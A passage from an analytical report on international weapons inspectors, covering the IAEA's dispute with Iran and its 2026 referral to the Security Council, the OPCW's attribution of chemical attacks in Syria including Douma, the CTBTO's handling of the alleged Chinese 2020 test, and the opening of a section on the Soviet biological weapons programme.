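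Grossi attended indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more. Inspectors returned to Bushehr at the start of June. On 10 June the Board adopted another resolution, which again postponed a referral.

On 17 June Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would address the enriched uranium, including by diluting it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) described inspections as about to restart. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July. Iran later refused visits even to an undamaged research reactor and laboratories in Tehran, according to a Persian version of Grossi's November report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای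 امنیت* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger opposed the resolution. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes.

Grossi's next report, dated 13 November 2026, said the Agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The Agency cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, or of about 8,600 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By the Agency's yardstick, the 60 per cent uranium would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The 440.9 kg figure is an estimate for the day the first attacks began, and inspectors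 had physically verified 432.9 kg of it. Some of the uranium may lie under rubble. The Agency is reporting what it cannot verify, so neither Iran's critics nor its defenders can treat the report as evidence of where the uranium went.

The Isfahan plant is the other large gap in what inspectors know. They have never seen it, do not know exactly where it is and cannot say whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Iran may also have centrifuges that the Agency has been unable to count since 2021. An uninspected plant and uncounted centrifuges would make a secret enrichment programme possible, but neither proves that one exists.

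On 19 November the four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the Agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Both sides still held these positions in early December.

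### The case for and against the agency

Western governments argue that they are asking Iran only to meet its existing obligations. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Quad called reporting non-compliance to the UN in New York a mandatory duty under the IAEA Statute and listed the meetings at which the Board had delayed the report to give Iran more time. They maintain that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors from the damaged sites. They also argue that if the Board ignored a proven breach, other governments would conclude that safeguards are optional.

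Iran sees itself as a victim being blamed for an attack. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in November 2026 that before the strikes the Agency had known where Iran's material was "to the last gram", according to TRT Haber's *İran, nükleer denetimlerin durma nedenini ABD ve İsrail saldırılarına bağladı*. He recalled that after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Agency's member states adopted about ten resolutions condemning the attack. The Board's resolutions of November 2025 and of June and September 2026 did not mention the strikes on Iran. Iran's mission in Vienna has also accused Grossi of a double standard over attacks on nuclear facilities, according to Press TV's *Iran’s Vienna mission slams Grossi’s ‘selective outrage’ over attacks on nuclear facilities* (2026).

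Russia accepts that the safeguards agreement binds Iran but says it was not written for a country under bombardment. Ulyanov thought Iran was justified in wanting guarantees against further attacks before inspections resumed. He credited Grossi with trying to be objective but was angry with the Board, where he said the sponsors of resolutions relied on a Western numerical majority. He said that Israel used the June 2025 resolution to justify its attack and that the November 2025 resolution undermined the Cairo agreement.

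China has made its case mainly through its votes and through joint statements with Russia and Iran. In their statement of 9 September 2026, the three governments said the referral lacked a legal basis and risked politicising "what should fundamentally remain a technical matter". China thus objects more to the Board's use of the Agency's findings than to the findings themselves. In 2006, however, it voted to refer Iran.

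### The secretariat's findings

These complaints concern three actors, and the charge of politicisation is much stronger against some than others. It is weakest against the secretariat, whose central finding rests on physical samples from places its own inspectors visited. Iran disputes how the uranium got there. Because the finding concerned nuclear material, it falls within the Agency's mandate even on Iran's narrow reading. Gharibabadi called the evidence fabricated Israeli data, which may be a fair worry about some of the documents but does not explain the uranium particles in the samples.

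Nobody has been able to test the secretariat's findings on Iran as the Iraq Survey Group tested those on Iraq. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped a weapons programme in 2003, which fits the secretariat's dates, but the agencies and the secretariat may have used some of the same sources. The secretariat also avoided claiming more than it knew. In 2025 it did not report a current weapons programme, and in 2026 it has reported gaps in its knowledge rather than missing uranium.

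The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first of the American and Israeli attacks, over conduct going back to 2019. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, was therefore wrong to say that the supposed non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, as he did according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The Arms Control Association's account of the referral also wrongly places the finding after the attacks, in June 2026, when Iran had already closed the bombed sites. Iran's refusal to give inspectors access since the attacks is a separate breach, for which it has a better excuse.

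### The Board's votes

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | Refer North Korea | 28 | 2 | 4 |
| February 2006 | Refer Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Find Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Report under restored UN resolutions | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Repeat the finding and demand access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| September 2026 | Refer Iran | 23 | 3 | 8 |

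The timing of the Board's decisions is plainly political. The Western powers describe referral as mandatory, yet they and other Board members postponed it for 15 months, through five consecutive meetings, while diplomacy continued. In practice, the duty worked much like a choice. This weakens the claim that the Board was only carrying out the Statute, though it does not make the referral wrong, and the delay gave Iran several opportunities to avoid it.

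Western states and their close allies cannot supply 23 of 35 votes by themselves, so Ulyanov's complaint about a Western majority explains less than he suggests. The Board's membership changes only after the General Conference each September, so the same governments took part in the last three votes in the table. Over those ten months, four votes moved from abstention to support. Iran's continued refusal seems to have persuaded a few undecided governments, although American pressure could have had the same effect, and the totals are consistent with either.

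The Board followed the same procedure when it referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council then adopted sanctions with Russian and Chinese support. In 2026 both countries opposed the referral. The Agency's formal power to trigger consequences was the same, but relations among the Council's permanent members had changed, and the United States had since abandoned a deal that Iran was complying with.

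### The attacks on inspected sites

The attacks did the most damage to verification. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, and they had measured nearly all of the uranium that nobody can now find. Verification then began to recover slowly. Ulyanov says that by early 2026 the Agency had been able to work at every facility the first strikes missed, and the second round of attacks ended that progress.

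Israel struck Iran the day after the IAEA Board's finding of June 2025, and the war of 2026 began the day after the date of the Agency's quarterly report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (27 February 2026). Such campaigns take more than a day to prepare, so neither document can have caused the decision to attack. The finding could still serve as a justification, and inspectors cannot stop a government from using a sound report for its own ends, as they learned before the invasion of Iraq.

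Grossi told the Board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked, and recalled General Conference resolutions that treat such attacks as violations of the UN Charter. Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers outright. The Board's silence about the strikes is harder to defend than his caution. Najafi is right that its resolutions demanded access without mentioning why inspectors had lost it. One sentence about the strikes would have done little harm and removed an obvious sign of partiality.

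The attacks also give Iran the reason for secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, which is unrelated to building a bomb. If Iran reported its uranium's location and the information leaked, it might lose the uranium in the next air raid. Washington made this fear more credible in November 2026 by offering $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the money could tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information.

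This explanation fits the uranium stockpile and perhaps the Isfahan plant. It fits the undamaged research reactor in Tehran less well, because the reactor's location is publicly known and inspectors had been there after the first attacks. A government that wanted only to protect its uranium could have kept the less sensitive sites open, as Iran did until February 2026. By closing them as well, Iran seems to be using access as a bargaining chip. Pezeshkian nearly said so in September, when he told Fox News that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

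### Grossi's candidacy

Grossi was campaigning to become UN Secretary-General while his agency was issuing these reports. He needs the consent of permanent members of the Security Council that want opposite things from him on Iran, so any wording that pleases one of them can look like an attempt to win its support.

In the Council's tenth straw poll, on 30 November 2026, he received seven votes of encouragement and eight of discouragement, three of them from permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. The other two permanent members backed him (Mejor Informado, 2026). At least one of the three Western powers that sponsored the referral must therefore have voted against him. If his handling of Iran had simply made him the West's candidate, all three should have supported him, and only Russia and China, among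 the permanent members, should have opposed him. But the ballot is secret, and governments judge candidates on much besides Iran, including their region and sex, so the poll cannot establish that he is impartial, or even that the permanent members think he is. A rule against seeking another UN post while in office would spare future Directors General suspicion about their impartiality.

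## Syria: whether chemical weapons inspectors may name the attacker

In North Korea and Iran, governments argued mostly about where inspectors could go, but in Syria they argued mainly about whether inspectors who had established that a chemical attack took place could also name the attacker. Since 2013, four international teams that differed in what they were allowed to conclude have investigated chemical attacks in the Syrian war. Syria is therefore the best available test of how limits on inspectors' conclusions affect their credibility and effectiveness.

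### From fact-finding to attribution

Reports of chemical attacks multiplied in early 2013. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the UN Secretary-General, rather than the OPCW, sent a team. *Countering the Use of Chemical Weapons in Syria* (Becker-Jakob 2019) reports that the team investigated seven incidents and found chemical use confirmed or highly likely in four. One was the sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, on 21 August 2013. Casualty estimates for that attack range from just over 300 to about 1,500. The team's mandate was only to establish facts, and it did not say who was responsible. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, while Syria and Russia blamed opposition fighters.

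Under threat of Western air strikes, Syria joined the Convention that September and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemical agents. The attacks continued, many of them with chlorine, which is also an ordinary industrial chemical. In 2014 the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, created the Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used as weapons, but not who had used them. By February 2019 it had considered more than 80 allegations and found that such use was confirmed or highly likely in 41. The Global Public Policy Institute counted 336 attacks, using videos, witnesses and other open sources. Becker-Jakob attributes such gaps mainly to differences in method. The OPCW had the strictest rules and was the only body that analysed its own samples, although the fighting often kept its inspectors away from the sites.

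In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN-OPCW mechanism to identify the perpetrators where the Fact-Finding Mission had found that chemical weapons had likely been used. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and Islamic State for two (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*). Russia, Syria and Iran called its reports biased. Russia vetoed an extension on 24 October 2017 and another in November, which ended the mechanism. Western governments did not support Russian proposals for a body with a mandate beyond Syria.

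The dates make it unlikely that Russia objected to attribution in principle. It agreed to renew the mechanism in November 2016, after investigators had blamed Syrian forces for chlorine attacks. It cast its first veto two days before they reported on the April 2017 sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Their finding against Syria was more damaging than the earlier ones, because Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin.

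### The vote of June 2018

Britain and ten other states then took the matter to the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. On 27 June 2018, a special session of the conference told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24 with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish in *Chemical weapons*. Abstentions did not count, so the motion had the two-thirds majority it needed. Russia pointed out that 111 of the 193 members had not supported it, but that figure includes many that abstained or did not vote.

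India, South Africa, the Philippines and Viet Nam were among the opponents, so resistance extended beyond Syria's allies. Malaysia's ambassador later called the decision a "rushed job".

The new power covered only attacks in Syria that the Fact-Finding Mission had confirmed or found likely and on which the joint mechanism had not reported. Members also affirmed that perpetrators should be identified wherever chemical weapons are used, but they gave the secretariat no general authority to identify them. Fernando Arias, Üzümcü's successor, told members in OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025) that in 2018 such authority had been "out of the question". For any other country, members must decide case by case whether to grant it, or the country itself can ask for technical help with a national investigation. This fits delegation theory's prediction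 that states grant the widest powers over others.

### Did attribution exceed the Convention?

Russia argued that the Convention gives no part of the OPCW the power to attribute attacks, so members could add that power only by amending the treaty. It also argued that attribution is a step towards coercing a state, which only the Security Council may do. Under that second argument, Russia could have vetoed any investigation of its ally. Syria added that the sponsors had pushed the decision through with threats and intimidation.

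India agreed that perpetrators must answer for their acts, but it raised a different concern in *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (Indian Embassy in the Netherlands, 2018). It thought the change would give the Director-General "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and make the investigator a judge as well.

*The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) sets out the opponents' legal case most fully. Orakhelashvili notes that a vote can follow correct procedure and still exceed an organisation's powers, a distinction the International Court of Justice drew in 1996. He distinguishes verification, which concerns what weapons a state possesses and whether it has declared them truthfully, from attribution, which concerns its conduct in a conflict. The Convention gives the secretariat mainly preparatory and advisory work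 and requires it to bring doubts about compliance to the Executive Council. He argues that the 2018 decision sent those doubts back to the secretariat.

The majority's answer is in the decision itself, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). The Conference relied on its power to oversee the Convention and review compliance. It also relied on a paragraph in the treaty's annex that already requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report anything they learn that might identify the origin of the weapons. The Conference used similar language when it asked for "all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons used in Syria.

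The majority has the stronger case. The annex deals expressly with use, which weakens the claim that verification is only about possession. The Convention also tells the secretariat to carry out functions that the Conference delegates to it, a clause Orakhelashvili quotes but gives little weight. He accepts that attribution is not inherently outside the OPCW's competence or reserved to the Security Council. However, no court has ruled on the question, and the legal argument does not resolve India's worry. Governments still formally decide what follows from a report, but most people will treat inspectors' finding that an air force gassed a town as the verdict.

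### Reasonable grounds

Arias gave the work to a new Investigation and Identification Team. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" to believe, which is usual for international fact-finding bodies and lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. A finding at this level can still justify a diplomatic response or a criminal investigation.

In its first report, in April 2020, the team concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, using sarin in two attacks and chlorine in the third, which hit a hospital. The OPCW's secretariat had never before formally accused a member of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. By January 2026 the team had issued five reports, attributing six incidents to Syrian government forces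 and one, a mustard gas attack on Marea in 2015, to Islamic State. The latest report, on Kafr Zeita, describes a Syrian helicopter dropping at least one pressurised cylinder onto a cave system in October 2016 (OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026)).

In response to the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and its remaining weapons, and to resolve the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office. Syria was the first member to receive such a penalty, according to Newsday. It remained bound by all its obligations and could still attend meetings.

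Despite the penalty, the Assad government never completed any of the three tasks. The evidence that naming attackers deters them is also weak. The joint mechanism first blamed Syrian forces in August 2016, and the sarin attacks on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun came the following spring. Large attacks became rarer after 2018, but by then the government had retaken most of the opposition's strongholds and Western states had bombed government sites twice.

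### Douma

Government forces were besieging Douma, a town east of Damascus, when dozens of people died there on 7 April 2018. A week later, before any inspector had reported, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian government targets. These three permanent members of the Security Council therefore had a stake in a finding that a chemical attack had taken place, while Russia and Syria, which said the attack was staged, had a stake in a finding that it had not.

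In March 2019 the Fact-Finding Mission found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon in Douma. The mission had no mandate to assign blame, but it described yellow gas cylinders that had struck two buildings from above. This strongly suggested that the government's side was responsible, because only that side flew aircraft over Douma.

Two former OPCW inspectors disputed the mission's findings. Ian Henderson, an engineer who had examined the sites, argued in an assessment leaked in May 2019 that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from the air. The other, who had worked on the mission's early drafts, complained that managers had removed evidence that did not fit a chlorine attack. The OPCW responded in February 2020 by releasing the results of an inquiry by outside investigators, who found that the two men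 had breached confidentiality. The investigators also found that the men had lacked the full evidence because most of the analysis took place after their involvement ended. Arias stood by the mission's conclusions.

This was a weak reply to a technical criticism. The inquiry examined how the documents had leaked and what part the two men had played, and it left open whether Henderson was right about the cylinders. The OPCW would have done better to publish a detailed rebuttal or let outside engineers test the rival explanations.

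The Investigation and Identification Team later did much of that testing. After an inquiry from January 2021 to December 2022, it reported that at least one helicopter of the army's elite Tiger Forces had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings, killing 43 people whom it identified by name. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*, the team drew on 70 samples, 66 interviews, satellite images and ballistic tests. It could not substantiate theories that opposition fighters had planted the cylinders and the bodies, or that the gas had leaked from a nearby insurgent warehouse. It also identified four suspects in one air force unit but did not publish their names.

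The attribution is well supported, but people who distrusted the OPCW in 2019 had little reason to trust it more in 2023. The team belonged to the same secretariat whose work the dissenters had criticised, and neither Syria nor Russia co-operated with it.

The dispute is evidence against the idea that inspectors can protect their credibility by not naming the attacker. The dissenters challenged a report written under the narrow mandate, which covered only whether and how an attack had happened. Russia and Syria had also contested such findings before 2018. When physical evidence implicates one side, that side and its allies have the same reason to deny it whether or not inspectors name the attacker.

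### The cost in consensus

OPCW members normally decide by consensus. After June 2018 they voted on matters that had once been routine.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Attribution in Syria | 82 | 24 | 26 | Adopted |
| October 2018 | 2019 budget, in the Executive Council | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed |
| November 2018 | Chinese and Russian plan to review the new mandate | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
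| November 2018 | 2019 budget, in the full Conference | 99 | 27 | 18 | Adopted |
| November 2018 | Computer systems for attribution work | 94 | 26 | 23 | Adopted |
| April 2021 | Suspension of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Adopted |

The budget fell one vote short in the Council, where approval requires two-thirds of all 41 members, but the Conference later passed it. The 2018 Review Conference, a meeting held about every five years to review the Convention, ended without an agreed document. *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that disputes over Syria, the joint mechanism and attribution prevented agreement. A small number of states also blocked the outcome document of the next Review Conference, according to Britain's *Statement to the 28th Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (Roper, 2023).

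Some supporters of attribution had second thoughts as the measures against Syria accumulated. The United Arab Emirates voted for attribution in 2018, but after the Conference adopted a further decision on the chemical threat in November 2023, the UAE Mission to the UN called that decision unprecedented and urged members to protect the OPCW's technical character and consensus principle.

The new mandate cannot have caused all of this division. In March 2018 Britain accused Russia of poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent. On 13 April, six days after Douma and ten weeks before the vote, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian military intelligence officers preparing to hack the OPCW's networks from near its headquarters. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in the November 2023 election, and it attended the March 2026 session only as an observer (OPCW (2026)). Its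 invasion of Ukraine was probably a bigger reason for that loss than Syria was.

Still, the budget fight resulted directly from the June decision, because opponents objected to funding attribution. The OPCW kept its funding but could no longer count on deciding by consensus. More than 80 states were willing to outvote the rest, and the opponents stayed in the Convention. In October 2025 Russia's representative was still saying that attribution exceeded the Convention and caused distrust of the OPCW (TASS's *OPCW's new 'blame office' undermines organization's credibility*).

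### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. When Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, a member of the Investigation and Identification Team entered Syria for the first time. Teams began visiting suspected sites in March.

Assad's government had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The secretariat had information on more than 100 others and had visited over 20 locations by May 2026, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. The new authorities arranged interviews with former weapons experts and had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents by June.

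In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at sites in central Syria and near the northern coast. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council in June that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta (UN News' *Syria*). Russia's delegate replied that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself" and was assigning blame too quickly. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, and in early November they found what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons. Ibrahim (2026) reports both developments for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, citing a speech by Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior.

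The work has had setbacks. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria reported them to the OPCW, and inspectors left the country for several weeks in the spring of 2026 for security reasons.

On 9 July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states co-sponsored. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all three tasks set in 2020 first, and it had not done so. Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the secretariat's 26 questions about the original declaration remained open in late June. The Council could still act because the Conference had decided in November 2025 to let it take progress into account, for Syria only and without creating a precedent.

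Members thus relaxed a technical condition for a political reason, which was sensible because the new government was opening the sites its predecessor had hidden. The consensus is a sign of better relations with Syria, but it is little evidence of agreement on attribution, on which Russia has not changed its position.

### Testing the earlier findings

From 2014 the secretariat had reported that it could not accept Syria's declaration as accurate and complete. The new evidence confirms that doubt, and on 15 June 2026 Syria amended the declaration to add facilities, munitions and storage sites. The evidence also confirms the Conference's 2018 inference that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole arsenal. The secretariat avoided a false clearance by certifying only the destruction of what Syria had declared. Russia and Iran were less careful, and cited Syria's supposedly successful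 disarmament as a reason to doubt that it was behind the attacks.

For more than a decade the secretariat knew that Syria's declaration had gaps, but it could not see the hidden weapons, and no member requested a challenge inspection. Authority to name attackers solved neither problem, and it took a change of government to settle the matter.

The attributions remain largely untested. The Ghouta-type rockets show that Assad's government kept such weapons, which makes it more likely that the government was responsible for that attack. But Ghouta fell outside the mandates of both the joint mechanism and the Investigation and Identification Team, so the find does not test their conclusions. The hidden bombs also provide little evidence about Douma, where the weapon was a cylinder of industrial chlorine. They give some indirect support to the sarin findings at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, because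 they remove the objection that Syria had no chemical weapons left.

This check is also less independent than the Iraq Survey Group's, because the OPCW is examining its own past conclusions with help from a government that wants Assad's crimes exposed. The weaker independence matters little for munitions that inspectors have found and destroyed, but it will matter more for testimony and documents about who gave orders. The secretariat has asked Damascus for military logs, daily reports and flight records. If records for 7 April 2018 survive and outside experts can authenticate them, they would provide the first real test of the Douma finding.

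## The test-ban monitor and the biological treaty without inspectors

The OPCW's staff are now authorized to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. The CTBTO's staff only report what their sensors record, and the Biological Weapons Convention does not give anyone even a monitoring role.

### A network without a treaty in force

The CTBTO has certified 307 of its planned 337 facilities. They record vibrations in the ground and sound in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive traces. Robert Floyd, the organization's head, told the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* in autumn 2026 that the network's designers had aimed to detect explosions equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The network can now detect 500 tonnes anywhere, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Floyd expects further improvement but says the network will never detect explosions with yields close to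 zero, which the treaty also bans.

The network detected all six North Korean tests. More than 100 facilities picked up the last one, in 2017, within hours, according to CTBTO's *The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945* (2026). North Korea announced these tests, so they confirm that the network can detect openly conducted explosions, but they provide little evidence of whether it can detect small ones that a government tries to hide.

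States support the monitoring network more than the treaty itself. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but still runs 32 facilities and sends their data to Vienna. China has a weaker record. According to the Polish institute PISM (2026), a 2020 US State Department report noted that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named states to enter into force, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States.

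### The accusation of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of testing nuclear weapons in secret. In his speech, which the United States circulated in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he said one test took place on 22 June 2020. He said China was also preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and had hidden its activities by decoupling, which means exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock waves.

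Floyd replied the same day, in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026), that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time. More detailed analyses had not changed that finding. He gave the 500-tonne threshold and mentioned that the treaty had ways to address smaller explosions once in force, but he did not say outright that a smaller test was possible.

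On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave the time of the alleged Chinese test as 09:18 GMT and its magnitude as 2.75. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's main test site at Lop Nur, had recorded the signal, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. In a second statement that day, published by the CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

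The statements are compatible, but few readers of the first would have expected the second. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change unexplained. The seismologist Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, provides a likely reason. The bulletin that CTBTO analysts review lists only one event in the region that day, at 10:38, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for a possible test. The bulletin did not include the 09:18 signals, so the staff may have examined them closely only after Washington specified the minute.

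By then China had used the first statement. On 11 February its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, quoted Floyd's finding without the 500-tonne threshold and said it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). But the empty bulletin was hardly evidence either way, because a small, muffled test would probably have left it empty too. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note in *Nuclear Testing* that China still denied the test after the second statement but did not comment on the seismic events.

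Yeaw scorned Floyd's first statement, saying that Floyd should "reassess priorities" if his staff could not notice low-yield tests and calling the treaty "basically a fig leaf", according to AFP's *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests* (2026). Yet the Kazakh station Yeaw relied on belongs to the CTBTO's network. Each government used the part of the network's output that suited it, and neither accused the staff of falsifying data.

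### How much the signal can show

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, also found the signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards and so tends to produce strong compressional waves, while an earthquake produces more shear waves. This signal had the pattern of an explosion, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake can look similar when the evidence comes mainly from one station. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

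The signal's strength gives only an apparent yield, which would be far too low if China had muffled the blast. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which found that a cavity in hard rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. The largest recorded reduction, in salt, was by a factor of 70. The table applies these factors to two estimates for the 2020 event.

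| Source of estimate | Apparent yield (tonnes) | Actual yield if muffled in rock | Actual yield if muffled in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| US State Department | 10 | 200 to 400 | 700 |
| NORSAR | 3 to 15 | 60 to 600 | 210 to 1,050 |

Analysts disagree about which factor to use. Liang writes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, think the site suits decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. They saw no significant change between satellite images of one tunnel area from March and June 2020, which neither supports nor disproves the accusation.

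*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, judges the evidence inconclusive but takes the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing alternative explanation. Its technical argument is weaker because it assumes muffling to reach a yield of 200 to 400 tonnes, then treats that yield as a strong sign that the explosion was nuclear. Without muffling, the same signal could come from 10 tonnes of ordinary explosive.

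SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing, but the coordinates the CTBTO published don't support this. The two locations are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi puts both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. The collapse theory could still be right, because locations for such weak signals are rough.

Kitov searched three days of the network's recordings for signals resembling those of known earlier events, a method that can detect much weaker events than routine processing does. He found 30 candidate events in the region, 12 of them on 22 June. Most happened during the day at places with a history of seismic activity, which suggests mining and other industry. A computer produced this list and no analyst has reviewed it, so it mainly shows how much activity falls below the network's usual detection threshold. The accusation was still unconfirmed in October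 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

### The powers the CTBTO lacks

*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), delivered in Geneva on 23 February, lists the three tools that cannot be used until the treaty enters into force: confidence-building measures, consultation and clarification, and on-site inspections.

Confidence-building measures would probably have helped least. States would give notice of chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more, and a 10-tonne mining blast would fall far below that level, though Osugi thinks such notice might have prevented the suspicion. Under the clarification procedure, China would have had 48 hours to answer an American request. China could still have given a false answer, but it would have found it harder to deny the accusation without discussing the signals.

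Only an inspection requested soon after the event could have produced direct evidence of a nuclear explosion. Inspectors would look for aftershocks and for radioactive gases seeping from the ground. One of the most useful of these gases, argon-37, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. The United States made its accusation public more than five years after the event, when none would have remained. An inspection area may be no more than 50 kilometres across, so one inspection could not have covered both of the CTBTO's published locations. The United States would have had to choose a site, probably with help from its own intelligence, and win a vote in the treaty's Executive Council.

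An inspection that found nothing would not have cleared China, because the inspectors might have searched the wrong place. If they had found something, the treaty's members would still have had to make the final judgement. An inspection would therefore have given the United States a chance to prove a real test, but China would have found it much harder to prove that it had not tested.

The United States, which accuses China of conducting a nuclear test, and China itself are both among the nine states holding up the treaty. Some steps don't require it to be in force. The Biden administration invited observers from the other four recognised nuclear powers to its Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined, according to SWP. Yeaw says China also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States permits near its Nevada site (Associated Press' *US sheds light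 on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). The CTBTO cannot yet carry out inspections, but in 2026 it rehearsed one in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused or its ally may have a veto. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not to look for a secret factory.

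The Soviet Union, one of the three depositary governments that keep the convention's official texts, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected an accident at a military laboratory, while Moscow blamed tainted meat. Soviet doctors presented the meat explanation in Washington in 1988, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Meselson and his colleagues then investigated in the city and reported in *Science* in 1994 that most of the victims had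 lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

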